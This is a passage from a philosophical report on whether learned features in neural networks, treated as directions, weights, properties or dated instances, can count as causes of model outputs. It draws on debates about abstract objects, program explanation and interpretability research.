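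In 1934, the philosopher C. D. Broad raised a well-known objection to treating things as causes. A cause should settle when its effect happens, but a thing can exist for years without doing anything. A network's weights have this problem, because they are the same whether the answer is "yes" or "no". Baron-Schmitt replies that the timing comes from truths *about* the thing. Quinn's existence doesn't settle when the victim falls, but the truth that Quinn shoves him at a certain moment does, given the circumstances. Similarly, the chip was there all day, but the truth that f rose above 3 at noon accounts for the "yes" just afterwards.

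This also helps with a problem with the phrase "f's being above 3". Jonathan Bennett argued that phrases of this form name propositions, not events. "Quinn's shove" names an event, and we can count shoves, but "Quinn's shoving him forcefully" behaves grammatically like "that Quinn shoved him forcefully". If he is right, "f's being above 3 caused the answer" appears to mean that a proposition caused the answer. Bennett accepted for a time that true propositions are causes, which would make abstract causes very common. But in a 1998 letter to Lewis, he wrote that the cause of a death must be "some part or aspect of the actual world".

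On Baron-Schmitt's account, "f's being above 3 caused the answer" means that the chip caused the answer by having f above 3. The sentence can then be literally true of Tuesday's run even though the only cause was the chip, not an abstract object.

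## The view that features explain outputs without producing them

"The chip caused the answer by having f above 3" gives the feature some role, because the chip had many other properties at noon that we couldn't put after the word "by". In papers from 1988 and 1990, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed an account of what that role could be if the feature doesn't produce the answer. Their examples included beliefs, biological traits and the cohesion of a group. They did not write about neural networks, but their account applies to networks with little change.

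### The square peg and the round hole

Suppose a square peg won't go into a round hole whose diameter equals the side of the square. Juvshik quotes two explanations from Jackson and Pettit. One is that the peg is square, and the other is that a particular part of the peg overlaps the rim and is impenetrable. If the sides are 2 centimetres long, the hole has a radius of 1 centimetre, but each corner is about 1.41 centimetres from the centre of the peg. The geometry therefore guarantees that some part will block the peg however one turns it, but doesn't determine which part.

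Jackson and Pettit call the impenetrability of that part causally efficacious and the squareness only causally relevant. They say that squareness *programs* for the presence of a blocking part, much as a computer program ensures that certain things happen although the machinery makes them happen. They call an explanation that cites the squareness a *program explanation* and one that cites the particular corner a *process explanation*. *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists* (Beebee 2017) discusses another of their examples, in which a conductor is annoyed because someone coughed. Fred's cough caused the annoyance, but Mary's or Harry's would have too.

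In the toy network, if f is above 3, the activation must be one for which the last layer outputs "yes". On Tuesday the activation was (3, 4), but (5, 2.5) would have given the same output. The process explanation of Tuesday's output is that the last layer multiplied 3 by 0.6 and 4 by 0.8 and got a total above 3, while the program explanation is that f was above 3.

The program explanation contains information that the process explanation lacks. Someone who knows only which corner hit the rim might expect the peg to fit after a quarter turn. Similarly, someone who knows only that (3, 4) led to "yes" can't tell what (5, 2.5) would have led to. The account also distinguishes f from g, because g = 0 guarantees neither answer.

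However, a condition can guarantee a "yes" and still include irrelevant detail, as "f was above 3 and it was Tuesday" does, so we still need something like proportionality to exclude that detail. The process explanation is also less basic than it looks, because the number 3 in h1 seems to program for a pattern of charge in the chip just as f programs for the activation.

### Why types may have no causal work to do

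Juvshik uses program explanation to defend the standard view that abstract objects cause nothing, and gives two arguments for that view. One adapts Kim's exclusion argument to types and their instances. When someone hears Mozart's *Requiem*, sound waves from a performance reach the ear, and physiology can in principle explain the whole experience. Adding the work itself as a second cause explains nothing further, so the simpler theory is that only the performance is a cause.

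This argument rests on simplicity. Juvshik does not deny that types exist, since they explain, though not causally, how one work can have many performances. But a defender of causation by types has fewer replies to the exclusion argument than a defender of mental causation. The instance of f's being 5 could be the same event as the activation's being (3, 4), and then the two would not compete as causes. A type can't be identical to one of its instances, and if it has no location, it can't be part of one either. The main remaining reply is that the effect has two sufficient causes. Juvshik objects that we have no reason to believe in the extra cause, which is the objection Sider takes seriously.

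Juvshik then considers whether the type might be the more proportional cause. A professionally trained musician hears a virtuoso performance of the *Requiem* and cries. The musician would not have cried if the players had been amateurs or if the piece had been on the radio, even though it would still have been the *Requiem*. Hearing the work was therefore not enough, and the proportional cause was hearing that performance. But another listener might cry at any performance, however bad. Juvshik concedes that the work itself is then the proportional cause, and that the exclusion argument fails in such cases if causes are difference-makers. Juvshik does not refute that view of causes, but points out that program explanation accounts for both listeners' tears without making the work a cause.

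The concession matters more for networks than for music, because few people cry at every performance of a piece, but the toy network outputs "yes" for every activation with f above 3. The network resembles the second listener when we consider only the output "yes", but it resembles the musician when we consider an exact pair of outputs, such as 2f and g, because a different activation with f above 3 would give a different pair.

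It is doubtful, however, that the type caused even the second listener's tears. The listener cried because someone performed the *Requiem* that evening. If nobody had, the listener would not have cried, but the work would still have existed. On Dodd's view, types exist at all times, so the type's existence can't make the difference between an evening with tears and one without.

This is also a problem for Juvshik's own proposal that the type programs for its instances. The squareness of this peg guarantees a blocking corner, but the existence of the *Requiem* doesn't guarantee a performance, and Juvshik accepts that a type can exist without instances. In the network, the fact that f is above 3 *in this run* guarantees a suitable activation, but the existence of a direction or a type doesn't.

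### From causation to time and from time to space

Juvshik, in *Relativity and the Causal Efficacy of Abstract Objects*, gives a separate argument with three premises:

- If something is causally efficacious, it has a location in time.
- If something has a location in time, it has a location in spacetime.
- If something has a location in spacetime, it is not abstract.

It follows that no abstract object can have effects. The argument is aimed at philosophers such as Dodd, who say that types exist in time, which lets them have effects, but not in space, which lets them still count as abstract.

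The premise that causes must exist in time is plausible, because causes usually come before their effects, and even simultaneous or backward causation would relate things that have dates. Sam Baron and Kristie Miller object that a world with space but no time could contain two entangled particles, one of which depends counterfactually on the other. Juvshik replies that anything with a place in our world also has a time, so the example doesn't show that types can be causes. Juvshik adds that if counterfactual dependence is enough for causation, numbers cause far too much. Many philosophers think that the number 4 exists necessarily. If so, no possible situation lacks it, and "if the number 4 had not existed, I would not have got out of bed" is trivially true. The number 4 would then be a cause of everything that happens.

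A stronger objection is that only events need dates. The number two seems to be involved in a two-car pile-up, and redness in someone's seeing a red apple. If an object can be a cause by taking part in an event, as Friedell holds, it may be enough for the event to have a time and place. Juvshik replies that if the number is part of the pile-up, then the pile-up is both abstract and concrete, which the usual distinction rules out. If it isn't a part, someone needs to explain how it is involved. Juvshik also says that the type would be a redundant second cause, but this repeats the exclusion argument, so the relativity argument does not refute the objection on its own.

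The second premise comes from physics. In Newtonian physics, distance in space and distance in time are separate quantities, so something could in principle have a position in time alone. Relativity combines them into one quantity, the spacetime interval. In the simplest case, for two events separated by a time t and a distance d, the interval is

(ct)² − d²

where c is the speed of light. Observers in relative motion disagree about t and about d, but they agree about the interval. Juvshik concludes that there are no purely temporal relations for a type to have, so a type that is in time must be in spacetime. As Juvshik says, this applies only to worlds with physics like ours, but that is enough for an argument about actual networks.

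Dodd's best reply is probably that "types exist at all times" does not describe a relation of the kind that physics measures. It may mean only that, at any time, it is true that the type exists. Juvshik allows something similar for novels, which on Amie Thomasson's view come into existence with their first copy but have no location in time or space. If a date of origin doesn't place a novel in time, existing at all times may not place a type in spacetime. But Dodd put types in time so that they could be causes, and if they are in time only in this sense, they may not meet the first premise's condition.

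The third premise follows from the usual definition of an abstract object as one without a location in spacetime. Sam Cowling and Wesley Cray suggest instead that an abstract object can exist *at* a region without occupying it. Juvshik replies that this distinction needs explaining, and that the argument works just as well if causes have to *occupy* a time.

A bigger difficulty is that some apparently abstract objects seem to have locations. The set whose only member is Socrates seems to be wherever Socrates is, and some philosophers hold that a property is located wherever something has it. Juvshik gives several ways to deny that such sets are located abstract objects, and says that properties with locations are not abstract. This saves the premise, but we then have to know whether a feature has a location before we can use the argument against it.

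### What follows for directions, weights, properties and instances

Juvshik's arguments apply most clearly to the direction v as a mathematical object. The pair (0.6, 0.8) has no location in space or time, and it is the same in every run, so it doesn't even program for one answer rather than another. "The direction caused the answer" can be true only as shorthand for another claim, such as that an activation had a large projection onto v.

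The stored weights are physical states of a memory chip, so neither argument rules them out as causes. The arguments don't rule out the dated instance, f's being above 3 at noon on Tuesday, either. Juvshik explicitly denies that property instances with locations are abstract, and in the exclusion argument for types, the type has nothing left to cause because the instance already causes the output. Someone could still argue that the voltages in the chip cause the output and the instance doesn't, but that would be Kim's original argument.

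The repeatable property of having f above 3 is a harder case. If it exists outside space and time, both arguments count against it. If it is present in every chip that has it, the relativity argument doesn't apply. The exclusion argument might still apply, but it is less persuasive because the property is then in the chip along with its instance.

A researcher can therefore accept both of Juvshik's conclusions and still say that the bridge feature caused a reply, as long as they mean that one particular high value of the feature caused it.

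### What researchers would lose if features were not efficacious

If features explain outputs without producing them, researchers can still use them to predict outputs. List and Menzies describe work by Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. From these recordings, an algorithm predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The algorithm used average firing rates, and many different sequences of firings have the same average. Andersen's goal was to build prosthetics that paralysed people could control with their intentions. Such a device would work equally well whether the average firing rate produces a movement or only programs for a sequence of firings that produces it.

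Beebee argues that we would also keep explanation and control if epiphenomenalism were true, that is, if mental properties played no causal role. Suppose Sally is getting ready too slowly because she thinks her train leaves in half an hour, when it actually leaves in twenty minutes. If I point at the clock, I change her belief and thereby the brain state that was making her slow. I can do this while knowing almost nothing about her brain, and the property of having that belief doesn't need to cause anything. Similarly, we still learn something about the causal history of what someone said from "he said 'ouch' because he was in pain", since he might have been acting in a play. The particular event of his being in pain also still has effects, because it is a physical event.

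Beebee's point about control applies differently to networks, because a researcher can overwrite h1 and h2 directly, whereas we usually have to change people's brain states by changing their beliefs. The researcher therefore doesn't need f to control the toy network. A feature like f is still useful in a layer with thousands of numbers, because a researcher who doesn't know its direction doesn't know which changes to make.

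Beebee takes epiphenomenalism seriously because of a difficulty with properties that we *define* by their effects. A soporific, for example, is a substance that tends to cause sleep. If a pill puts someone to sleep, its chemistry is causally relevant, and counting its being soporific as relevant too would count the same thing twice. Mental properties also have many possible realizers, but Beebee expects a difference-making account to solve that problem.

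Beebee makes the point with an invented property. Something is a "letter-maker" if it is in a state that typically causes letters to appear on Beebee's screen and typically results, at least partly, from Beebee being at the computer. Beebee's pet, Fang, is standing on the "k" key, so Fang is a letter-maker. If Fang had not been one, no "k" would have appeared. Yet it seems wrong to say that being a letter-maker helped cause the "k".

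This could easily happen with features. The toy feature avoids the problem because its formula, 0.6h1 + 0.8h2, doesn't mention the answer, and one has to examine the last layer to learn that a value above 3 leads to "yes". But suppose someone defines the bridge feature as whatever internal state makes the network answer "yes". Then saying that the bridge feature caused the "yes" is like saying that the pill worked because it was soporific. Definitions that require a feature to be causally relevant, like the one Barez and colleagues use, carry some of this risk.

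Beebee agrees with Jackson and Pettit that a property can be explanatory without producing anything, but objects to their later use of "causally relevant" for such properties. Beebee thinks causal relevance is a distinctively causal role, which a merely explanatory property doesn't have. Jackson and Pettit once call such a property "perfectly inert", which Beebee takes as a sign that they are not fully committed to giving it a causal role. If "causally relevant" means only "figures in a correct causal explanation", this part of the dispute is mostly about words.

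### Producing an effect and making a difference to it

So denying that features produce outputs has little effect on prediction, explanation or control, but it could still be informative about how an output came about. Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that "cause" covers two relations between events. An effect *depends* on a cause if it would not have happened without the cause. A cause *produces* an effect if it helps bring the effect about, which requires a continuous chain of events between them.

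Dependence and production usually go together, but Hall describes cases in which only one holds. In one, Suzy is flying a bombing mission, and Billy, far away, shoots down an enemy who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no physical process connects the two. In another, Suzy throws a rock that breaks a bottle. Her throw produces the breaking, but the breaking does not depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

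We can build both cases into the toy network. In one version, an alarm neuron subtracts 4 from f when the passage contains an insult, unless a blocking neuron switches the alarm off. In another, a backup neuron adds 4 when the passage contains the word "bridge" but f is below 3.

| Version and run | f | Added or subtracted | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm: insult, blocking neuron active | 5 | 0 | 5 | yes |
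| Alarm: insult, blocking neuron switched off | 5 | −4 | 1 | no |
| Backup: normal run | 5 | 0 | 5 | yes |
| Backup: f lowered from outside | 1.4 | +4 | 5.4 | yes |

The answer depends on the blocking neuron in the alarm case, although that neuron contributes nothing to the total of 5. In the backup case, f supplies the whole total in the normal run, but the answer doesn't depend on f. "Relevant but not efficacious" is a useful description of the blocking neuron in such cases because it captures something about how the network reached its answer.

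Hall also shows that we can't always chain dependences. Suppose that the insult activates the blocking neuron. The blocking neuron's activity then depends on the insult, and the answer "yes" depends on the blocking neuron. But the answer doesn't depend on the insult, since without it there would have been no alarm to block. Hall holds that production, by contrast, is transitive, so if one event produces a second and the second produces a third, the first produces the third. When the arrows in a circuit diagram stand for dependence, then, a path of arrows from the input to the output isn't enough to show that the input caused the output.

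Whether production or dependence matters depends on the purpose. If all you want is for your team to win, and it will certainly win without you but will probably lose if you play, you should stay on the bench, even though you could help produce a victory only by playing. Decisions should therefore be based on dependence, and a researcher who wants to change an output should look for what it depends on. Explanations can use either relation. That f was 5 is a good answer to what led to the "yes", while the active blocking neuron explains why the network said "yes" *despite the insult*.

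Some philosophers would say that only production is really causation. Hall grants that production seems more central, since people hesitate to say that Billy's shot caused the bombing, but thinks dependence plays too large a part in decisions and explanations for us to deny that it is causal. Dependence also seems to be the only way something that didn't happen can be a cause. In *Metaphysics of Causation*, Kistler (2025) surveys six families of theories, including those based on counterfactual dependence, interventions, and processes and mechanisms, and concludes that none gives a complete reductive analysis of causation, though some can complement one another.

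None of this shows that the activation produces the answer and the feature doesn't. The blocking neuron and f affect the total by different routes, but f's being 5 and h's being (3, 4) concern the same activation at the same moment. Hall's account is about wholly distinct events, so it doesn't favor either as the producer. If only events produce effects, then neither the property of being (3, 4) nor the property of having f equal to 5 produces the answer, since both are properties of an event that produces it.

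Defending the asymmetry requires saying that some *properties* are efficacious and others aren't, as Jackson and Pettit do when they contrast impenetrability with squareness, and it requires a test for efficacy. Some theories identify production with the transfer of energy or another conserved quantity. But by that test, the charges in the chip are efficacious, and the numbers 3 and 4 are no more efficacious than the number 5.

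A drug example from List and Menzies has the same structure. Any regular dose of at least 150 milligrams cures an illness, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150. On their account, the fact that the dose was *at least* 150 milligrams made the difference, because 200 would also have worked. A defender of production could say that the exact dose cured the patient, since anyone who takes at least 150 milligrams takes some exact amount. Both sides would expect the same recoveries at every dose, so a trial couldn't settle their disagreement.

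In one sense, however, the toy feature does produce the answer. The last layer adds 1.8 and 3.2, and the computer holds the result, 5, before comparing it with 3. Holding the 5 is a separate event that happens after the activation (3, 4) and before the "yes", so it is one of the events that produce the answer. The same is true of a neuron's value when later layers use it. It need not be true of a sparse autoencoder's unit, because the model can run without computing that unit's value. So whether a feature produces an output depends partly on whether the network, as built, computes that feature.

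## Where the comparison with abstract objects breaks down

Features recur across inputs, days and copies of the same weights, which makes them similar to symphonies and novels. Otherwise, they are less like abstract objects than one would expect from the arguments about music and literature, and most of the differences affect what a feature could cause.

### Whether separately trained models share features

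Copies of one network share features because they share weights. It would be more striking if networks trained from scratch by different teams ended up with the same features. A feature would then belong to no particular network, much as the number 7 belongs to no particular group of seven things.

The best-known claim of this kind is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that models' internal representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even if one model handles images and another text, because the representations are all approaching a shared statistical model of the world.

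Researchers test this by comparing how each network arranges the same inputs. They can't compare activations number by number, because (3, 4) in one network may be unrelated to (3, 4) in another. Suppose two networks process passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, the Brooklyn Bridge and a bakery. The three activations lie at 0, 1 and 10 along a line in one network, and at 0, 1 and 3 in the other. Each passage has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but the distances differ. Some measures count shared neighbours like these. Others, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs.

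*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One reason is width. When each activation contains many numbers and researchers test few inputs, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated activations. Counts of shared neighbours are much less affected. With n inputs and k neighbours for each, the expected overlap by chance is k/(n − 1), which is 1% for 1,001 inputs and 10 neighbours. The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers give 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers give 2,304, and the best of 2,304 chance scores is usually higher than the best of 144.

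Gröger's team corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling one model's activations so that they no longer matched the other model's inputs, recalculating the score each time, and counting only similarity beyond what shuffling produced. After this correction, the convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Models still shared nearest neighbours, even across images and text, but the distances to those neighbours did not match.

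The correction is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that global convergence can disappear because of how the correction treats the best match over many layers, so they consider the question of global convergence open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

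Some of the similarity between models may have little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms with dissimilar spellings. This is roughly what we would expect if most of the models had learned which words tend to occur together.

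Even the best-supported result, that models share nearest neighbours, doesn't show that they share features. Two networks could arrange passages in similar neighbourhoods without having any unit in common. Researchers have also begun to look for matches between individual features. *SharedSAE* (2026), for example, proposes one dictionary of features for several language models.

If two networks had matching bridge features, the shared feature type would have more instances, but this would not show that it has effects of its own. Each network's answers would still come from its own activations, and similar training data could explain the match. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence.

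### The time and place of an instance

Unlike the number 7, which has no time or place, the bridge feature's instance in Tuesday's run occurred at noon in a particular chip. It could therefore come just before its effect and be physically connected to it. The same is true of a performance of a symphony, so in this respect features differ more from numbers than from musical works.

Large models make the "place" more complicated. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) summarises a paper in which the philosopher David Chalmers asks what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. Chalmers rejects both the model and any particular piece of hardware as the answer, because providers run many conversations on the same chips and can move a conversation to other chips without the user noticing. In the abstract for his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language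 Models*, he favours a virtual entity that belongs to the thread of a conversation.

An instance of a feature is much smaller than a conversation. It belongs to one layer's activation for one token, so it ends long before the conversation moves to other hardware. If several chips share the calculation, the instance still has a location, spread across them.

### How features begin and end

Before training, the toy network had random weights and nothing in it detected bridges. Training produced a feature that did, and further training could remove it. Numbers don't start or stop existing in this way, so features may be more like novels, which seem to exist only because someone wrote them.

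*Creating abstract objects* (Friedell 2021) surveys the view that people create some abstract objects. On Amie Thomasson's version, a novel depends on concrete things such as manuscripts. It comes into existence when the author produces a manuscript, but it never causes anything, and the author interacts only with the manuscript. Similarly, in an example from Christy Mag Uidhir, someone who builds a doghouse also brings into existence the set whose only member is that doghouse, but the set doesn't keep the dog dry. So even if features are created abstract objects, it doesn't follow that they have effects.

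Nurbay Irmak replies that a novel differs from such a set because the author intends to create a novel. By this standard, most features would be more like the set, since nobody intended the toy network to use 0.6 and 0.8. Friedell doubts that this intention matters so much. If Ursula Le Guin had hated the idea of creating abstract objects, she would plausibly still have created a novel by writing the manuscript.

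Jerrold Levinson's view of music is a compromise between discovery and creation. A structure of sounds exists eternally, but a composer who selects it in a certain way creates a new object, the structure *as indicated* by that composer. One could similarly say that the pair (0.6, 0.8) is eternal, while the direction as this network uses it began during training. But training seems to have brought about only the fact that the network's weights have certain values, and we can explain how that fact affects the answers without adding another object.

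Features also begin differently from symphonies. There seems to be no exact moment at which Amy Beach's *Gaelic Symphony* came into existence, which troubles philosophers who think that existence can't be vague. Sandcastles don't raise this problem, because while children pile up wet sand, the pile definitely exists, and it is vague only whether it is a sandcastle yet. Daniel Korman argues that a half-composed symphony has no counterpart to the pile of sand, though Friedell thinks that a sufficiently generous account of what exists would include one.

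Induction heads formed over billions of tokens of training, and it may be vague when the first one existed. But the network's weights had exact values at every step, and so did the activations they produced for any given text. The only vagueness is about when those weights began to count as an induction head. In this respect a feature is more like a sandcastle than an abstract object, because its history consists of changes to concrete things.

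Similarly, if a researcher removes a feature by retraining one copy of the toy network until nothing in it responds to bridges, only that copy's weights and answers change. Other copies still have the feature, and the pair (0.6, 0.8) stays the same.

### Strength and boundaries

A feature comes in amounts, whereas Beethoven's Fifth does not, although its performances can differ in volume or accuracy. The amount matters whenever the effect is an exact logit and not just a "yes". A feature's value can also be negative, which has no equivalent in performances of the Fifth. For example, the activation (−1, −1) has a feature value of −1.4.

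A feature is therefore more like a physical quantity, such as temperature. Many rooms can have the same temperature, and many arrangements of molecules can produce it, but we readily say that a rise in temperature melted some ice. The comparison doesn't refute the exclusion argument, since one could claim that only the molecules melted the ice. But it makes us less tempted to think of a feature as a single object present in every run. A defender of types could introduce a separate type for each value, but the network's output would then depend on how these types are ordered and spaced, which is the same as depending on a quantity.

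Types and learned features also differ in what sets their boundaries. Dodd defines a type by the condition its instances must meet. The toy network itself sets such a condition for its feature, because the last layer compares f with 3, but in a sparse autoencoder the boundary depends on the design that researchers chose. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses autoencoders of two designs. One sets a unit's value to zero if it falls below a threshold that the autoencoder learns separately for each unit. The other keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

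Suppose the bridge unit has a value of 3.5 before this step, and there are two other units. These are the results with a threshold of 3 and with a design that keeps the two largest values:

| Values of the other units | Bridge unit with a threshold of 3 | Bridge unit if only the two largest values survive |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 1 | active | active |
| 6 and 4 | active | inactive |

In the design that keeps the two largest values, whether the bridge unit counts as active depends on how strong the other units are. The boundary also depends on the layer and the dictionary of directions the researchers use. Two autoencoders can work about equally well with different units. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) discusses this problem.

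Each combination of layer, threshold and dictionary could be treated as its own type, with an exact condition. This is consistent, but it produces a great many types, and a researcher who says "the bridge feature" hasn't specified which one they mean. On this view, the threshold itself is also unlikely to have any effect, because when the language model runs without the autoencoder, its later layers can't be affected by a threshold that exists only in the autoencoder. If the output rises smoothly with the underlying quantity, "the unit was active" describes the cause only roughly, just as "it was a hot day" only roughly describes why ice melted.

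### What an edit changes

Researchers can also edit the weights that carry a feature. If someone changes the 0.6 in the toy network's last layer to 0, the activation (3, 4) gives a total of 3.2, so the answer is still "yes". But (5, 2.5) now gives only 2, so its answer changes to "no". Nobody can edit the number 7 this way, and repainting the 7 on a front door changes the door without changing the number.

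The edit makes the network use the pair (0, 0.8) instead of (0.6, 0.8), but it doesn't change the pair (0.6, 0.8) itself. So researchers' ability to edit features is evidence that the stored weights have effects, not that the direction does.

For an interventionist, the edit also makes the weights' causal role clearer. The weights explain why two versions of the network give different answers to the passage that produces (5, 2.5), though they can't explain why one version gives different answers to different passages.

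### A function does nothing until a machine runs it

This report has so far treated the network as a physical thing, with weights on a chip, but many researchers describe networks as mathematical objects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call them deterministic functions from inputs to outputs. They consider interpretability a strange kind of natural science because it studies things that are both artificial and formal. Researchers know every weight and can calculate any output, yet they still need experiments to find out how the network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit to explain what they observed.

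They add that researchers can intervene on a network at any point, with arbitrarily high precision. That is puzzling if the network is literally a function, because nobody can change which output a function pairs with an input. If a researcher replaces (3, 4) with (0.84, 1.12) halfway through a calculation, the program calculates a different function, and the original function stays the same. The researcher has altered a run of the program on a machine. The sum 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 was already more than 3 before anyone built a computer, but no "yes" appeared on a screen until a machine ran the program.

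Ayonrinde and Jaburi can accept this answer because they distinguish an algorithm from its physical implementation. But they also want explanations of networks to be causal, so we need to know how a causal explanation can be about something formal.

*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012) gives an account that would explain this. It argues that a computation is an abstract specification of causal organisation, and that a physical system implements it if the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. More exactly, the computation's states can be matched with types of physical state so that whenever the computation's rules lead from one state to another, the physical state matching the first reliably causes the one matching the second.

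A chip implements the toy network, for example, only if the voltages that stand for (3, 4) cause the voltages that stand for "yes". The chip must also be built so that the voltages for (4, 0.5) *would* cause a "no", even if no passage ever produces them. This condition answers Hilary Putnam's worry that almost any object implements almost any simple computation, because we can label the states it happened to go through to match the computation. We can label a rock's states this way for ten minutes, but the rock wouldn't have gone into the right states if the computation had started differently.

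On this account, physical states cause other physical states. The function specifies which states lead to which, but it isn't an additional cause. The account also treats features differently depending on whether they have their own place in the physical system. Chalmers suggests that each part of a computation's state should naturally correspond to a distinct region of that system. In the toy network, h1 and h2 each have a place in memory, and f gets one when the last layer stores the total, but a direction that no layer computes never gets one.

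Chalmers calls a property an *organisational invariant* if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts. Flying isn't one, because an aeroplane on the ground can have the same pattern as one in the air. Chalmers uses the idea to argue that most mental properties are organisational invariants, but having f above 3 seems to be one too, since it survives a move to a different kind of chip. Each instance of such a property belongs to some physical machine, but the property doesn't depend on any particular material, which helps explain why features seem abstract.

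### Abstract objects in brains and networks

Some philosophers place abstract objects themselves in the physical world. Percy (2023), in *Your red isn't my red!*, proposes Connectionist Structuralism, the view that an abstract object such as redness or squareness corresponds to a part of an individual's brain that works in the same way as some group of nodes and connections in a suitable artificial network. Abstract objects are then located in every brain or other information-processing system that can form them and has reason to. Percy says that AI researchers often assume something like this without stating it. The main claim covers only properties that we can perceive, and Percy gives only an outline for mathematical objects.

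If this is right, the bridge feature in a network could be an abstract object and also have ordinary physical effects. But the proposal gives up much of what made features resemble types. Percy concludes that your redness and mine are probably not identical, though similar enough for practical purposes. By the same reasoning, two separately trained networks would have two similar bridge features, not a single feature with instances in both.

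The thing in the brain may also be only someone's concept of redness, rather than redness itself. Tomatoes were presumably red before any brain could form the concept. If Percy's structures are concepts, their effects don't show that abstract objects have effects. In a network, such structures would be vehicles, and it was never difficult to explain how vehicles have effects.

### Whether digital objects have causal powers

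Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion from virtual reality. Chalmers (2018), in *The Virtual and the Real*, argues that a virtual cat is neither a fiction nor an illusion but a real digital object. Fraser (2024), in *The Social Reality of Virtual Worlds*, sets out the main argument, which has two premises:

- Virtual objects have certain causal powers, such as the power to affect users and other virtual objects.
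- Digital objects really have those powers, and nothing else does.

Virtual objects are therefore digital objects. Chalmers uses "bit" to mean a particular physical realisation of a 1 or a 0, typically a transistor with a high or low voltage. A data structure is an array of bits, so it has a location, though that location may be scattered. It can also move to different hardware, as a wave moves through different water.

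By this standard, the activation (3, 4) in a chip's memory on Tuesday is a digital object with causal powers. So are the stored weights, and so is the total of 5 that the last layer holds. The value of an autoencoder's unit is also a data structure, but it is in the researchers' autoencoder, not in the language model it describes. To count f as a high-level data structure made of h1 and h2 even before the last layer adds them up, one would need evidence that later layers use the combination as a unit. Chalmers supports high-level data structures by pointing out that a system's design generally fixes how bits realise them, but this argument doesn't cover f, because nobody designed it.

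In *Virtual Realism*, Beisbart (2019) objects that Chalmers's view implies that too many objects are real. If a virtual cat is real, then so is every galaxy in an astronomer's simulation. Beisbart prefers to say that the cat and the galaxy are parts of fictional models that the computer describes. This may be right about cats and galaxies, but it doesn't count against features as vehicles. Treating a feature as a vehicle doesn't require the toy network to contain a bridge, and the voltages that carry the network's feature value aren't fictional.

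Fraser accepts that data structures have causal powers, but denies that virtual objects are identical to them. In *Super Mario Bros*, Mario grows taller when he collects a mushroom. Suppose the program does this by replacing one data structure with another. We still count one Mario, because in the game's story he grew. If in the story a taller twin had taken his place, we would count two, though nothing in the computer would be different. Similarly, a researcher who finds one bridge direction in layer 10 and another in layer 20 may call both "the bridge feature" because the same label fits, although they are different numbers in different places.

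Fraser's other objection concerns two people playing a shooting game over a slow connection. For a moment, an avatar is dead on one computer and alive on the other. If a single digital object can have duplicate data structures on several computers at once, as Chalmers allows, then this avatar is both dead and not dead.

Chalmers's allowance would help someone who thinks that a repeatable feature is a cause, because the bridge feature could then be one digital object spread over a thousand machines. But that object would face Fraser's objection. At the same moment, f might be 5 on one machine and 1.4 on another, so the feature would be both active and inactive. One could reply that it is active in one place and inactive in another, just as a river can be wide in one place and narrow in another. But then the part in each machine causes that machine's answer, and that part is the instance.

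Other critics question the causal claims. *Illusionism about virtual causation* (2024) argues that virtual causation is an illusion and that realists oversimplify how virtual events relate to digital ones. In a game of virtual billiards, one ball seems to push another, but a program could calculate both balls' paths in advance. A circuit diagram could mislead in the same way if it showed an arrow from one feature to another when no component contributing to the later feature reads the earlier one. *The Social Furniture of Virtual Worlds* (2020) argues instead that data structures are fundamentally social objects. Even if that is true, the voltages in a chip would affect the next layer in the same way if nobody thought of them as data.

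Fraser proposes that a computer's states ground virtual objects, while social and other factors determine which objects those states ground. Something similar seems true of features. The hardware determines the feature's value in each run, and researchers partly determine which values count as instances of "the bridge feature", but only the hardware's contribution can affect the network's output.

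### The four candidates compared

The four things that "the feature" could name therefore resemble abstract objects to quite different degrees. The property is the hardest to classify, because philosophers disagree about whether a property is located where its instances are.

| Candidate | Location | Date | Can researchers edit it? | Causal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction (0.6, 0.8) | None | None | No, but they can make the network use a different direction | Probably not a cause, but a label for something in the hardware |
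| The stored weights | Every memory that holds a copy | From training until someone overwrites or deletes them | Yes | A standing condition of every answer; they explain differences between versions of the network, but not between passages |
| The property of having f above 3 | None, or wherever a machine has it | None, or whenever a machine has it | No, but they can change whether a run has it | Causally relevant to "yes"; whether it is efficacious is in dispute |
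| The instance in Tuesday's run | The chip or chips that carried out the run | Noon on Tuesday | Only during the run, by overwriting the activation | The best candidate for a cause that produces the answer, especially if the network itself computes f |

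## Whether what a feature represents does any causal work

Even if a feature's high value caused an output on a particular occasion, what the feature represents may have played no part in causing it. For example, the high value of a feature f that represents bridges might cause a network to say "yes". This causal claim concerns only the feature as a vehicle, meaning the thing that carries the content. It could be true even if it is false that the network said "yes" because f represents bridges, since that further claim is about the content.

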